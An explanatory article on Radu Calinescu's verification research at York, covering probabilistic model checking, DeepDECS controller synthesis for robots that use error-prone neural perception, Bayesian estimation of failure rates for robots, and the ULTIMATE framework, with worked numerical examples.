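# Radu Calinescu's verification research and the assurance of autonomous systems at York

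## Probabilistic model checking and the York research group

Radu Calinescu is a professor of computer science at the University of York. He leads a team that develops mathematical methods for checking autonomous systems, which are machines that choose their own actions, such as mobile robots and partly self-driving cars. These methods give probabilistic guarantees. Nobody can prove that a robot in a busy warehouse will never hit anything, so the researchers model the robot and its surroundings and use the model to calculate how likely a collision is. This technique, called probabilistic model checking, is older than the team, and most of its foundations come from elsewhere. Much of the York work extends it to systems whose behaviour is only partly known, including those that perceive the world through a neural network.

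Neural networks are difficult to verify. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* that the long-established methods of formal software verification do not apply to deep neural networks, and that verification methods made for networks concentrate on robustness, meaning whether a small change to an input would change the network's answer. A network can pass a robustness check and still be wrong, since it may give the same wrong answer to every nearby input. Even when a network is nearly always right, its accuracy does not answer the operator's question, which is about the whole machine.

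The paper's running example is a robot that travels between two points in a warehouse. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another moving agent, and the robot must complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9. If each leg independently had a 1% chance of ending in a collision (an invented figure), the robot would complete ten legs safely with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and meet the requirement. Over eleven legs, the probability would fall to about 0.895, and the robot would fail the requirement with the same network. The controller (the software that chooses the next action) also affects the result, since one that waits whenever the prediction looks doubtful will have fewer collisions but a slower journey. Calculating the probability of a safe journey therefore requires a model of the whole system.

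### Markov chains, rewards and requirements

The usual model is a Markov chain, which represents a system as a finite set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities of the moves out of any state add up to 1. Each state records only the details that matter to the question at hand, such as "at waypoint 3, path clear", and carries labels such as "collision" or "done". The next move depends only on the present state, so the modeller has to include any relevant history in the states.

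That description fits a discrete-time chain, which moves in steps. In a continuous-time chain, each move has a rate instead of a probability, and the waiting times are exponentially distributed. A failure with a rate of two per hour, for example, occurs after half an hour on average. Engineers use continuous-time chains where timing matters, such as for component failures or jobs arriving in a queue.

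Modellers can also attach rewards to a chain, which are non-negative numbers on its states or moves. Despite the name, a reward often represents something undesirable, such as energy use. A robot might use energy both while standing at a waypoint and while driving to the next. Adding up the rewards along a route gives the energy for that route, and averaging over all routes, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected energy for the mission. One chain can carry several sets of rewards, say for time and for energy.

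Requirements need the same precision as the model. The York papers mostly write them in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, a formal language for statements about what a chain will do and how probably. The warehouse requirement becomes

P≥0.9 [ ¬collision U done ]

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In words: with probability at least 0.9, the robot avoids any collision until it is done. The formula is stricter than it looks. "Until" requires that the robot does eventually finish, so a robot that stays parked for ever avoids every collision and still fails. Another operator, F, means "eventually", and a question mark in place of the bound turns a requirement into a query: P=? [ F done ] stands for the probability of ever finishing. A matching operator for rewards covers expected time or energy.

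Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates whether a model meets such a requirement, and with what probability or expected cost. The model checker works on the equations that the chain defines, so it covers every possible route through the model, including routes too rare to turn up in a simulation. Running many simulations and counting the outcomes gives only an estimate with a statistical margin. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the earliest work to the 1980s, when the main aim was to show that algorithms using random choices were correct. Hansson and Jonsson published PCTL in 1994. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, at Oxford and Glasgow, also develop PRISM, one of the standard model checkers and the one that recurs in the York papers.

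The method can handle models far too large to analyse by hand. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that involved chains with more than ten billion states. Other applications have included airbags, pacemakers and railway infrastructure. In robotics, interest has shifted in recent years from checking a finished controller to generating one that meets its specification from the start.

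### A task that may need a second attempt

A chain with four states is small enough to solve on paper. Suppose a system's attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout, the system tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up. How likely is it to succeed eventually?

The chain takes a few lines in PRISM's modelling language. Each command has a condition to the left of the arrow and the possible changes of state, with their probabilities, to the right.

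```
dtmc
module task
  // 0 = attempting, 1 = timed out, 2 = success, 3 = failure
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0  -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [] s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query is P=? [ F s=2 ]. To answer it by hand, call the unknown probability x. The system can succeed at once, which contributes 0.8. Or it can time out (0.1) and try again (0.5), at which point it is back in its starting state, where the probability of eventual success is x by definition. Hence

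x = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × x

and so x = 0.8 / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.842.

That equation covers infinitely many histories. Success at the first attempt contributes 0.8, success after exactly one retry 0.04, and success after two 0.002, and the sum converges to 0.8421. The remaining 0.158 is the probability that the system fails or gives up. This model therefore meets a requirement of at least 0.8 but not one of at least 0.85. Expected rewards are calculated the same way. If the attempting state has a reward of 1, the expected number of attempts n satisfies n = 1 + 0.05n, which gives about 1.05.

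The answer assumes that only the present state matters, so a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If timeouts have a lasting cause, such as a blocked corridor, this overestimates the probability of success. For example, if every attempt after a timeout succeeds with probability only 0.4, times out with 0.5 and fails with 0.1, a retry leads to success with probability 0.4 / (1 − 0.25), about 0.533. The overall probability of success then drops to 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.533, or 0.827. The modeller can easily fix this by adding a separate state for attempts after a timeout, but has to know that it is needed, because a model checker will not detect the problem.

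Many systems that rely heavily on software need several interdependent models of different types. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) introduces ULTIMATE, a framework for verifying such models together. A later version, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, is titled *Verification of Multi Model Stochastic Systems* (2026).

### From checking a design to choosing one

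So far the retry probability of 0.5 has been a given. But it is a design decision, and somebody could have picked another value. Replace it with an unknown, r, and the same reasoning gives

x = 0.8 / (1 − 0.1r)

The model is now a parametric Markov chain, a chain in which some probabilities are unknowns, and the result is a formula that holds for every retry policy. The system succeeds with probability 0.8 if it never retries (r = 0) and 0.889 if it always retries (r = 1). No value of r raises the probability to 0.9, so a designer who needs 0.9 learns early that they have to improve the task itself.

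If the success probability must be at least 0.85, r must be at least 0.59. But retries take time, and the expected number of attempts, 1 / (1 − 0.1r), rises along with the success probability. If that number is capped at 1.08, r can be at most 0.74. Every design with r between 0.59 and 0.74 is therefore acceptable. These designs are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can improve on one objective without getting worse on the other, so a person has to choose among them.

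DeepDECS, the method that Calinescu and colleagues developed for systems with error-prone neural networks, starts the same way, by treating the controller's possible choices as the unknowns of a parametric Markov chain. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that much controller synthesis relies instead on Markov decision processes, which leave the choice of action open in each state. An algorithm then searches for the best policy.

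Not every unknown is a choice, though. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use a fruit-picking robot that first positions itself, then tries to pick, and after a failed pick either starts again or moves on to the next fruit. Write a for the probability that positioning works, b for the probability that a pick fails and r for the probability of starting again. The chance of getting the fruit is then

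a(1 − b) / (1 − abr)

A designer can set r, but a and b depend on the robot's arm, its cameras and the orchard, so somebody has to measure them. Gerasimou and Zhao stress that the heavy symbolic calculation behind the formula happens once, in advance, so when better measurements arrive the engineer only has to put in the new numbers.

A probabilistic guarantee is most vulnerable to errors in those measurements. Gerasimou and Zhao warn that inaccurate or outdated parameters produce misleading results, which lead to bad engineering decisions. Alasmari's *Probabilistic Model Checking Techniques for the Verification and Synthesis of Software Systems* (2021), a York doctoral thesis from Calinescu's group, puts the dependence on an accurate model first among the technique's limitations. In the retry example, a small error is enough to change the verdict. If the true chance of success per attempt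 is 0.75, with failure at 0.15, the overall probability falls from 0.842 to 0.789, and a system that had comfortably passed a requirement of 0.8 now fails it, even though the calculation was correct both times.

Good values for a, b and r can be hard to obtain. An expert on fruit-picking robots may not know how often a pick fails after successful positioning, but may well know that about 80% of 200 past missions succeeded and that the average mission took 4.75 seconds. Gerasimou and Zhao's method infers probability distributions for a, b and r from such whole-system figures, then uses them to predict something nobody recorded, such as energy use. Since many combinations of a, b and r produce the same 80%, the method returns a set of candidates. This seems a sensible way to use what people know, but the prediction still depends on the chain having the right states and moves.

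A probability from a model checker describes a model, so it does not by itself establish that the machine is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A model-checking result can be part of that evidence, but the safety case must also include arguments that the model fits the machine and that the requirement was the right one.

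### Calinescu's team and the York centre

York has a long record in both the calculation and the argument. Calinescu's team is called Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems and Processes. According to his York home page, *Radu Calinescu*, the team works on the theory of probabilistic modelling, engineering methods for safety-critical systems, and ways to make AI agents comply with social, legal and ethical norms. It tries these out in healthcare, assistive care and forest monitoring.

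Some of the team's work developed within the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York (2017) announced in November 2017. It had £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds engineering research and safety work, and £2 million from the university. The programme began in January 2018 under John McDermid, a specialist in the safety of software-controlled systems. Calinescu was its Safety of AI theme lead, according to an undated University of Sheffield biography, *Dr Radu Calinescu*. An older York page, also titled *Dr Radu Calinescu*, lists him as principal investigator of the programme's "Safety of AI Techniques" project from 2018 to 2022, while the *Our team* page of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists him as the programme's former "technical co-lead".

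The programme's successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, announced on 3 April 2024 and also a partnership between York and the Foundation. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, a period that covers both the programme and the centre. McDermid is the director and Ibrahim Habli the research director. Calinescu is a member of the academic team.

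Because so many groups overlap, it is easy to credit work to the wrong one. DeepDECS is Calinescu's work with colleagues at York, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Brasília. According to the University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems*, it came out of Safe-SCAD, the programme's project on cars that share control with a human driver. Calinescu led York's part of Safe-SCAD. The fruit-picking study is not York work, although Gerasimou, now at the Cyprus University of Technology, took a doctorate under Calinescu and later lectured at York. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, apply PRISM to an autonomous ship that meets conditions its designers had not planned for. Nearly all of them are at York and two also co-authored DeepDECS, but Calinescu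 is not an author. Other members of the centre, including Richard Hawkins, specialise in safety cases.

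## Designing a controller around a neural network that makes mistakes

The warehouse robot relies on a neural-network classifier, which assigns each input to one of two classes, "collision course" or "no collision". It will sometimes report "no collision" when another machine is about to cross the robot's path. More training may make such errors rarer, but it can't be relied on to eliminate them. With DeepDECS, an engineer leaves the trained network unchanged, measures how often it makes each kind of error, and looks for a controller that meets the requirements despite those errors.

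The engineer needs the classifier, a set of test inputs with known answers, a Markov chain of the system as it would behave with perfect perception, and the requirements in PCTL. The engineer then counts the classifier's errors, adds them to the Markov chain, and searches for the best controllers.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often inputs of each true class were assigned to each predicted class. DeepDECS can run with one matrix for the whole test set, but that matrix would not show that some inputs are much harder to classify than others. The method therefore allows checks on individual predictions. Each combination of check results gets its own confusion matrix, so two checks produce up to four. A prediction that passes a check is called verified, though it may still be wrong.

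Calinescu and colleagues apply two checks to each prediction. The first is based on confidence. A classifier gives each class a probability and picks the highest, but these raw probabilities are unreliable, so the team calibrates them, aiming for predictions with 80% confidence to be right about 80% of the time. A prediction passes if its calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. The second check is for local robustness. A prediction passes if no change to the input within a small distance (0.05 in the experiments) would change the predicted class. The team can prove this without trying every nearby input because an extra layer in the network calculates a limit on how fast the outputs can change.

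Neither check requires knowing the right answer, so both can also run while the robot is working. The controller receives the check results along with each prediction, and can act more cautiously when a prediction has not been verified.

For the robot and the confidence check, the paper gives these counts:

| True situation | Check result | Predicted "collision course" | Predicted "no collision" |
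|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | Verified | 2,302 | 180 |
| On a collision course | Unverified | 2,786 | 353 |
| Not on a collision course | Verified | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Not on a collision course | Unverified | 8,447 | 8,571 |

About 59% of the 49,000 test inputs pass the verification check. (Elsewhere the paper describes the test set as a fifth of 20,000 datapoints, or 4,000.) When there is no collision course, the classifier is right for 95% of verified inputs and 50% of unverified ones. On a collision course the check makes less difference, and accuracy is 93% for verified inputs and 89% for unverified ones.

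The method turns the counts into probabilities by dividing each one by the size of its whole true class. The test set has 5,621 collision-course inputs, so the probability that such an input is verified and wrongly classified is 180/5,621, or 0.032. The four probabilities for each true class then add up to 1, as the paper's general formula requires. The paper's worked example instead divides within each group (180 out of 2,482, or 0.07), so they add up to 2. The 0.07 is the error rate among inputs already known to be verified, which does not belong here in the model.

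### Adding the errors to the model

The perfect-perception model alternates between system actions, environment changes and controller decisions, and the controller can base its decisions on the true state of the environment. The second stage of DeepDECS adds variables for the classifier's prediction and the check results, and splits each change in the environment according to the measured probabilities. For example, if the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25, then the probability that it is on a collision course and has a verified "no collision" prediction is 0.25 × 0.032, or 0.008. The true state stays in the model because it determines whether the robot hits anything, but the controller's choices can no longer depend on it.

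A software tool makes these changes automatically, but a person still has to write the perfect-perception model. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that an engineer who knows the technique can write a small or medium-sized one within a few hours.

The robot's model covers one leg, from one waypoint to the next. Another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and in that case the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. When an agent is nearby, the robot either proceeds or waits for 5 time units and looks again. Otherwise, it proceeds. Travelling to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, and a collision adds 2.57.

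Write w₁ for the probability that the robot waits when it really is on a collision course, and w₂ for the probability that it waits when another agent is nearby but not on course to hit it. Each time the robot looks, it waits with probability r and proceeds into a collision with probability c, where

r = 0.8 (0.25 w₁ + 0.75 w₂)

c = 0.2 (1 − w₁)

A wait brings the robot back to its starting state, as a retry did in the earlier four-state example, and the same reasoning gives

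probability of collision = c / (1 − r)

expected time = 9.95 + 5r / (1 − r) + 2.57c / (1 − r)

A controller that follows the classifier's predictions waits after every "collision course" prediction. The counts give w₁ = 5,088/5,621 = 0.905 and w₂ = 9,713/43,379 = 0.224. A more cautious controller proceeds only after a verified "no collision" prediction, which raises w₁ to 0.968 and w₂ to 0.421. The results below are calculated from these formulas and the published counts, and do not appear in the paper.

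| Controller | Probability of no collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0.800 | 10.5 |
| Obey the classifier | 0.972 | 12.3 |
| Proceed only on a verified "no collision" | 0.988 | 14.0 |
| Reach the same 0.988 without the check | 0.988 | 22.6 |
| Ignore the classifier and wait until nothing is nearby | 1.000 | 30.0 |
| Perfect perception | 1.000 | 11.2 |

The check saves more than eight time units at the same level of safety. In this model, a robot with a verified "no collision" prediction is on a collision course 1.8% of the time, against 9.6% for an unverified one. Without the check, the controller cannot distinguish these cases. It can only become safer by waiting at random after "no collision" predictions, and to reach 0.988 it has to wait after 83% of them. The table also shows that the robot does not need a classifier to be safe, at least if each wait gives it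 a new, independent chance of a clear path. A robot that waits until it is alone never collides, but it is slower than one that uses the classifier.

The model covers a single leg. Over ten independent legs, a probability of 0.988 per leg falls to 0.89, just below the required 0.9. To meet the requirement for ten legs, the robot could also wait after 22% of its verified "no collision" predictions, which would take about 15.5 time units per leg.

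These calculations follow the paper's text in treating a leg with no other agent nearby as safe. The printed code, however, starts the robot in the "collision course" state, so read literally it would count a collision whenever the first look finds nobody there. No controller could then exceed 0.8. Since the paper reports controllers above 0.9, the starting value is probably a mistake, perhaps from an older numbering of the two classes that still appears elsewhere in the text.

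### Searching for controllers

With one check, the robot's controller has four settings, each of which is the probability of waiting after one combination of prediction and check result. Calinescu and colleagues vary each setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers. They run PRISM on every one, discard those that don't meet the safety requirement, and keep the Pareto-optimal ones.

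For larger problems they use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates so far. Neither approach is guaranteed to find the true optimum, which may lie between the grid points or in a region the algorithm never visits, so "Pareto-optimal" means the best the search found. This limitation does not affect the safety requirement, because the model checker tests each candidate against it.

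### Four theorems

The paper proves four theorems about the method. The first is that adding the errors always produces a valid Markov chain in which the controller's choices are independent of the true state of the environment. This rules out a controller that looks good in the analysis because it uses information the real one will not have.

The second theorem establishes that whatever a controller can achieve with the imperfect classifier, some controller could also achieve with perfect perception. This holds for the robot because its formulas contain only w₁ and w₂, so a robot that perceives everything correctly could get identical results by deliberately waiting with those probabilities. An engineer can use this as a quick early test, since there is no point in continuing with the classifier if even perfect perception cannot meet the requirements.

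The third theorem is that the reverse does not hold. Perfect perception allows w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the robot waits exactly when it should. With the real classifier, both situations sometimes lead to the same prediction and check result, so the controller has to treat them alike.

The fourth theorem, that an extra check never worsens the best achievable controller, has a simple proof. A new check splits each group of inputs in two. The controller can always make the same decision for both halves, and since their probabilities add up to that of the old group, it will then perform as before. Every old controller is still available, so the best achievable controller cannot get worse. Even a check that is reliably wrong would help, because the controller could do the opposite of what it suggests. The theorem applies to the model, with its error probabilities taken as exact. It does not cover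 the time a check takes to run, the difficulty of searching a larger set of controllers, or the less reliable estimates that come from smaller groups.

### The robot and the inattentive driver

Calinescu and colleagues evaluated DeepDECS in simulation on two systems. For the robot, a simple two-dimensional simulator of two moving discs supplied the data for training and testing a small network. The team compared controllers with no check, with each check alone and with both checks.

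Using both checks gave the best trade-offs between safety and time, and using neither gave the worst. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) measured the differences in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, an earlier version of the paper with a smaller dataset and a looser safety requirement. They calculated the average distance between the best controllers under perfect perception and the nearest ones that DeepDECS found. It was 0.20 with no check, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both, so either check alone gave most of the benefit.

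The preprint also reports tests of the robot controllers in the simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This is a useful test of the model, though an easy one, because the same simulator produced the data used to build it.

The second system monitors the driver of a car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over. A neural network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from data such as eye movement, heart rate and the car's speed. The controller can then activate any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The classifier's data came from people in a driving simulator, so its errors are mistakes about real drivers, but the controllers were never tested on real drivers.

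The requirements limit the expected risk over a 45-minute trip to 100 points and the expected nuisance to 6,000. In the preprint's model, which observes the driver every four seconds, a semi-attentive driver adds 1 risk point per observation and an inattentive one adds 4. The risk limit is therefore equal to 100 seconds of inattention. Each alert adds up to 20 nuisance points, with more added if the driver was already attentive. The designers chose these point values, so the usefulness of a guarantee depends on how well the values reflect actual risk and nuisance.

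With both checks, a controller for this system has twelve settings with eight options each, or about 69 billion combinations, so the team used the genetic algorithm. The confidence check helped far more than the robustness check here, and using both was only marginally better than confidence alone. In the preprint, the distance from perfect perception fell from 300 with no check to 78 with robustness, 48 with confidence and 41 with both. (The scale differs from the robot's because the objectives do.)

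As a baseline, the team also designed controllers on the assumption that the classifier is always right. For the robot, the predictions were too pessimistic, and only two designs appeared to meet the 0.9 requirement. The classifier raises many false alarms. By the counts above, it would classify 39% of encounters as collision courses, when the true figure is 25%. For the driver, no design appeared to meet both limits. The baseline shows that ignoring errors leads to wrong predictions, but the version of DeepDECS without checks is a fairer comparison for judging what the checks add.

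The method did not need much computing time. Designing the robot controllers took less than an hour on a laptop in every setup, and designing the driver controllers took five hours on five processors, a limit the team had set in advance. During operation, checking one prediction took between 0.2 milliseconds, for confidence alone, and 110.2 milliseconds, for both checks on the driver system. Even the longer time is far below the 30 seconds that, according to the paper, the relevant United Nations regulation allows a car to notice that its driver is unavailable.

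How well DeepDECS scales is less certain. The number of settings grows in proportion to the number of classes and system states, and exponentially with the number of checks. The genetic algorithm has handled more than 10⁸⁶ combinations in other work, but model checking slows down as models grow, and DeepDECS has only been tested with two and three classes. It also assumes that the network stays fixed and that the robot stays within its operational design domain, the conditions under which it should operate safely. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) relaxes the first assumption with a self-adaptive version, SADEEPDECS, which generates a new controller after the network is updated.

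### An aircraft that already has a controller

The same treatment of errors also works for assessing the safety of an existing controller. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal, Calinescu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

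Analysing a 24-layer network together with its camera would be extremely hard. The team divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, then replaced the network and camera with confusion matrices from 11,108 images. The resulting model is small, however large the network is. The team can use it to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line, and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

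TaxiNet put the position in the correct range for 62% of the images and the heading for 70%. Most of its errors were mild. Of the 7,024 images taken to the left or right of the line, it placed only 8 on the wrong side.

Standard checks did not suit this network, so the team made their own. They used a separate set of images to extract rules describing the internal network activity that tended to accompany large errors. If an image matches one of these rules, the system rejects it and takes another, aborting after a set number of consecutive rejections. About 82% of the images pass, and accuracy on those rises modestly, to 66% for position and 76% for heading.

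The effect on the aircraft is larger. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the check lowered the probability of both kinds of failure, with a very small probability of aborting. They show the probabilities as graphs, but their printed model is simple enough to work through by hand for three steering decisions, starting on the line and heading straight:

| Failure within three decisions | Without the check | With the check |
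|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the line | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turned more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

A gain of three to six percentage points in accuracy thus cuts both failure probabilities by more than half. Leaving the taxiway this quickly takes several errors in a row, so the effect of even a small reduction in the error rate compounds. The absolute probabilities are less reliable because the model has only five positions, so a single wrong turn can move the aircraft from the centre into the next range. A real aircraft may not move that far between two images. The probabilities are also worryingly high for three decisions, and they can only rise as the aircraft keeps going.

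PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second to analyse a run about ten times as long. When the team calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, they could not get beyond the three-decision case within two hours.

A single confusion matrix also averages over all the light and weather conditions in the test images, but a network that does well on average may do badly at dusk. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore estimates the error probabilities separately for each environmental condition.

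## Verifying robot missions when rates and conditions are uncertain

The error probabilities in the warehouse and taxiway studies came from tests on thousands of inputs. Engineers rarely have that much data for a robot on a remote mission, and may have to estimate a failure rate from only a few dozen hours of operation. A model of one part of the system may also need a value that can only be computed from a model of another part. Finally, the robot may leave its operational design domain, and the measured probabilities no longer apply outside it. York researchers have worked on each problem with a separate method.

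### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

Every transition in a continuous-time Markov chain needs a rate, which engineers can estimate by dividing the number of events by the hours of operation. But if a robot has caused no damage in 50 hours, this gives a damage rate of zero, and the model checker will compute a zero probability of damage. Bayesian inference avoids this by using observations to update a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an engineer believes about the rate in advance. When the event has never happened, though, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify an exact distribution.

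In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) require the engineer only to divide the possible rates into ranges and state a degree of belief for each. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The paper's first theorem gives the lowest and highest expected rates that any of these priors can produce after a period without the event, so the result is an interval.

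Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the damage rate is at most 0.001 per hour, and gives the other 10% to rates between 0.001 and 0.1 (invented figures). The robot then works for 50 hours without damage. If the true rate is λ, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−50λ). For any one prior, the updated expected rate is therefore

average of λe^(−50λ) / average of e^(−50λ)

with both averages taken over the prior. The highest result comes from a prior that puts the 90% at exactly 0.001 and the 10% at about 0.022. A rate of 0.022 is high enough to pull the average up, yet a robot with that rate still has a 34% chance of a clean record. The calculation is

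(0.9 × 0.951 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.336 × 0.0218) / (0.9 × 0.951 + 0.1 × 0.336) = 0.00179

The lowest result comes from putting the 90% at zero and the 10% at 0.1. It seems odd that the worst possible rate should produce the lowest estimate. But a robot that bad would get through 50 hours undamaged only 0.7% of the time, so the clean record all but rules it out:

(0.1 × 0.00674 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.00674) = 0.000075

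The interval is 0.000075 to 0.00179 per hour. Before the 50 hours without damage, the same beliefs gave an interval of 0.0001 to 0.0109, so those hours cut the upper end by a factor of six. Further hours without damage lower it less and less. Even unlimited operation without damage could not bring it below 0.001, because the engineer's beliefs are compatible with a rate of exactly 0.001.

The theorem limits the expected rate, an average over the rates the engineer still considers possible. It does not guarantee that the true rate lies within the interval, which is what Zhao and colleagues mean when they call their estimates robust. Under the prior that gives an expected rate of 0.00179, there is a 3.8% chance that the true rate is 0.022, about twelve times higher.

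Regular events, such as a cleaning attempt that fails, need a different estimator because the robot does observe them. The usual Bayesian formula for the rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

where n is the number of events in t hours, λ₀ is an expert's advance guess at the rate, and t₀ is the number of hours of observation that the guess is worth. Experts often disagree about both λ₀ and t₀, so the method accepts a range for each and returns the lowest and highest results.

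Suppose experts expect 1 to 2 failures per hour and give that estimate the same weight as 5 to 10 hours of observation. The robot then records 30 failures in 10 hours, a rate of 3 per hour, and the estimate becomes 2 to 2.67. After 300 failures in 100 hours, it is 2.82 to 2.95, which is closer but still excludes 3. The method can therefore recover from wrong beliefs, but it needs more data when the experts trusted those beliefs more. Zhao and colleagues also found slow recovery from strongly held wrong beliefs in their experiments. If the failure rate changes during the mission, the robot needs an additional method to detect the change.

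A model checker that accepts intervals then calculates an interval for each property of the mission. With the damage rates above, another 50 hours of work would have a 0.4% to 8.5% probability of causing damage. If the limit is 5%, a cautious controller cannot approve the plan, but it could approve about 28 hours of work.

### Cleaning the chains of a wind farm

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines. When marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or damage the chain or the robot. After a failure, the robot either tries again or skips the chain. Skipping avoids the risk of damage but requires another mission.

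The simulated mission had six chains. A plan specifies which of the remaining chains the robot will clean if necessary, so there are up to 64 plans. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot updates its rates and checks the plans again. A plan is acceptable if the probability of damage is at most 5% and the expected energy use is no more than the robot has left. The robot picks the acceptable plan that cleans the most chains, breaking ties at random.

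Chain 3 took three attempts. Four chains were left at that point and the plan had to include the current one, which leaves eight plans:

| Attempt at chain 3 | Acceptable plans | Chosen plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 1 | Failed |
| Second | 2 to 8 | 3, tied with 2 and 5 | Failed |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 5 | Cleaned |

Plan 1 cleans all four chains, while plans 2, 3 and 5 each skip one of the later ones. Each failed attempt used energy and lowered the estimate of how reliably the robot could clean, so it had to give up its more ambitious plans. By the time it was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three others, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

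One simulated run cannot show whether damage would occur in fewer than 5% of such missions. The result also depends heavily on the prior beliefs about the damage rate. The researchers put 88 to 89% of their belief on rates below roughly 10⁻⁸ and another 10% on rates up to roughly 10⁻⁷, but they state no ceiling for the remaining 1 to 2%. If there is none, their formula gives an upper estimate of at most about 0.008/t after t time units without damage, and almost all of that estimate comes from the remaining 1 to 2%. After 1,000 time units it would be about 0.000008, or some 80 times 10⁻⁷. The part of the prior with the most influence on the safety result is therefore the one an expert is likely to have considered least carefully.

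Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even partial beliefs can be hard to obtain and that building the Markov chain still takes expertise. They also expect computing time to grow as more complex robots and environments add unknown rates. The number of plans adds to the computation too, because it doubles with every additional chain in the mission. Model checking took nearly all of the computing time in the experiment.

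### Models that need each other's results

A single Markov chain was enough for the underwater robot. A robot that helps someone put on a jacket is harder to model because it has to manage the garment while keeping track of how the person is doing. Calinescu's team illustrates ULTIMATE, its framework for linked models, with a robot-assisted dressing example that has four models.

In the dressing example, one model describes a monitor that observes the user and another describes the monitor's controller. Each needs a value that has to come from the other, so a tool can't check them in order. ULTIMATE expresses this mutual dependence as equations and solves them together.

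As a made-up example, let x be the probability that the monitor reads the user's state correctly, and y the probability that the controller runs the monitor in a more accurate mode. Suppose the first model gives x = 0.7 + 0.2y, because the accurate mode helps, and the second gives y = 1 − 0.5x, because the controller uses that mode less when readings are good. Each value depends on the other, but the two equations together have one solution, x ≈ 0.82 and y ≈ 0.59.

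*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* describes a tool that handles Markov chains in discrete and continuous time, Markov decision processes, stochastic games (in which several parties make choices) and systems whose true state the controller cannot observe. The tool can also estimate unknown parameters from data or expert knowledge, using Bayesian or classical statistics. The team tried it on a suite of case studies and reports that it was general and effective.

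Linking models through single numbers can also hide a common cause. Suppose the user is restless 20% of the time. When the user is restless, the monitor misses signs of discomfort with probability 0.5, and the garment snags with the same probability. When the user is calm, both probabilities are 0.05. Each problem therefore has an average probability of 0.14. If one model passes only that average to another, the calculated probability of both problems occurring together is 0.14², or about 2%. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 5.2%. The modeller can prevent this error by passing separate values for restless and calm users.

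The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, supports this work. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists ULTIMATE, under Calinescu's name, as an active project in the programme's theory strand. The programme has £59 million and aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Researchers in the theory strand are developing the languages that people, and later AI systems, would use to write the models, requirements and proofs. The March 2025 preprint has no funding statement, so it is unclear whether ARIA funded it.

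In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), including Calinescu, model what happens when a garment snags. They calculate formulas for the main risks in advance, as Gerasimou and Zhao do for fruit picking. During dressing, the robot updates the probabilities used in these formulas from its sensors and the user's comments, giving recent observations more weight. If a risk exceeds its limit, the robot becomes more compliant or stops. One requirement is that the probability of the robot abandoning the task is at most 0.1.

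Rafiq and colleagues note that their model covers only snags and leaves out the robot's continuous movements. They also say that a robot that keeps monitoring a possible snag without acting is more likely to let it get worse undetected, but one of their formulas gives a lower risk in this case, because the model as printed counts the dressing as complete if the robot is still monitoring when the time for the movement runs out. A formula that takes microseconds to evaluate during operation repeats an error like this every time, however good the sensor data are.

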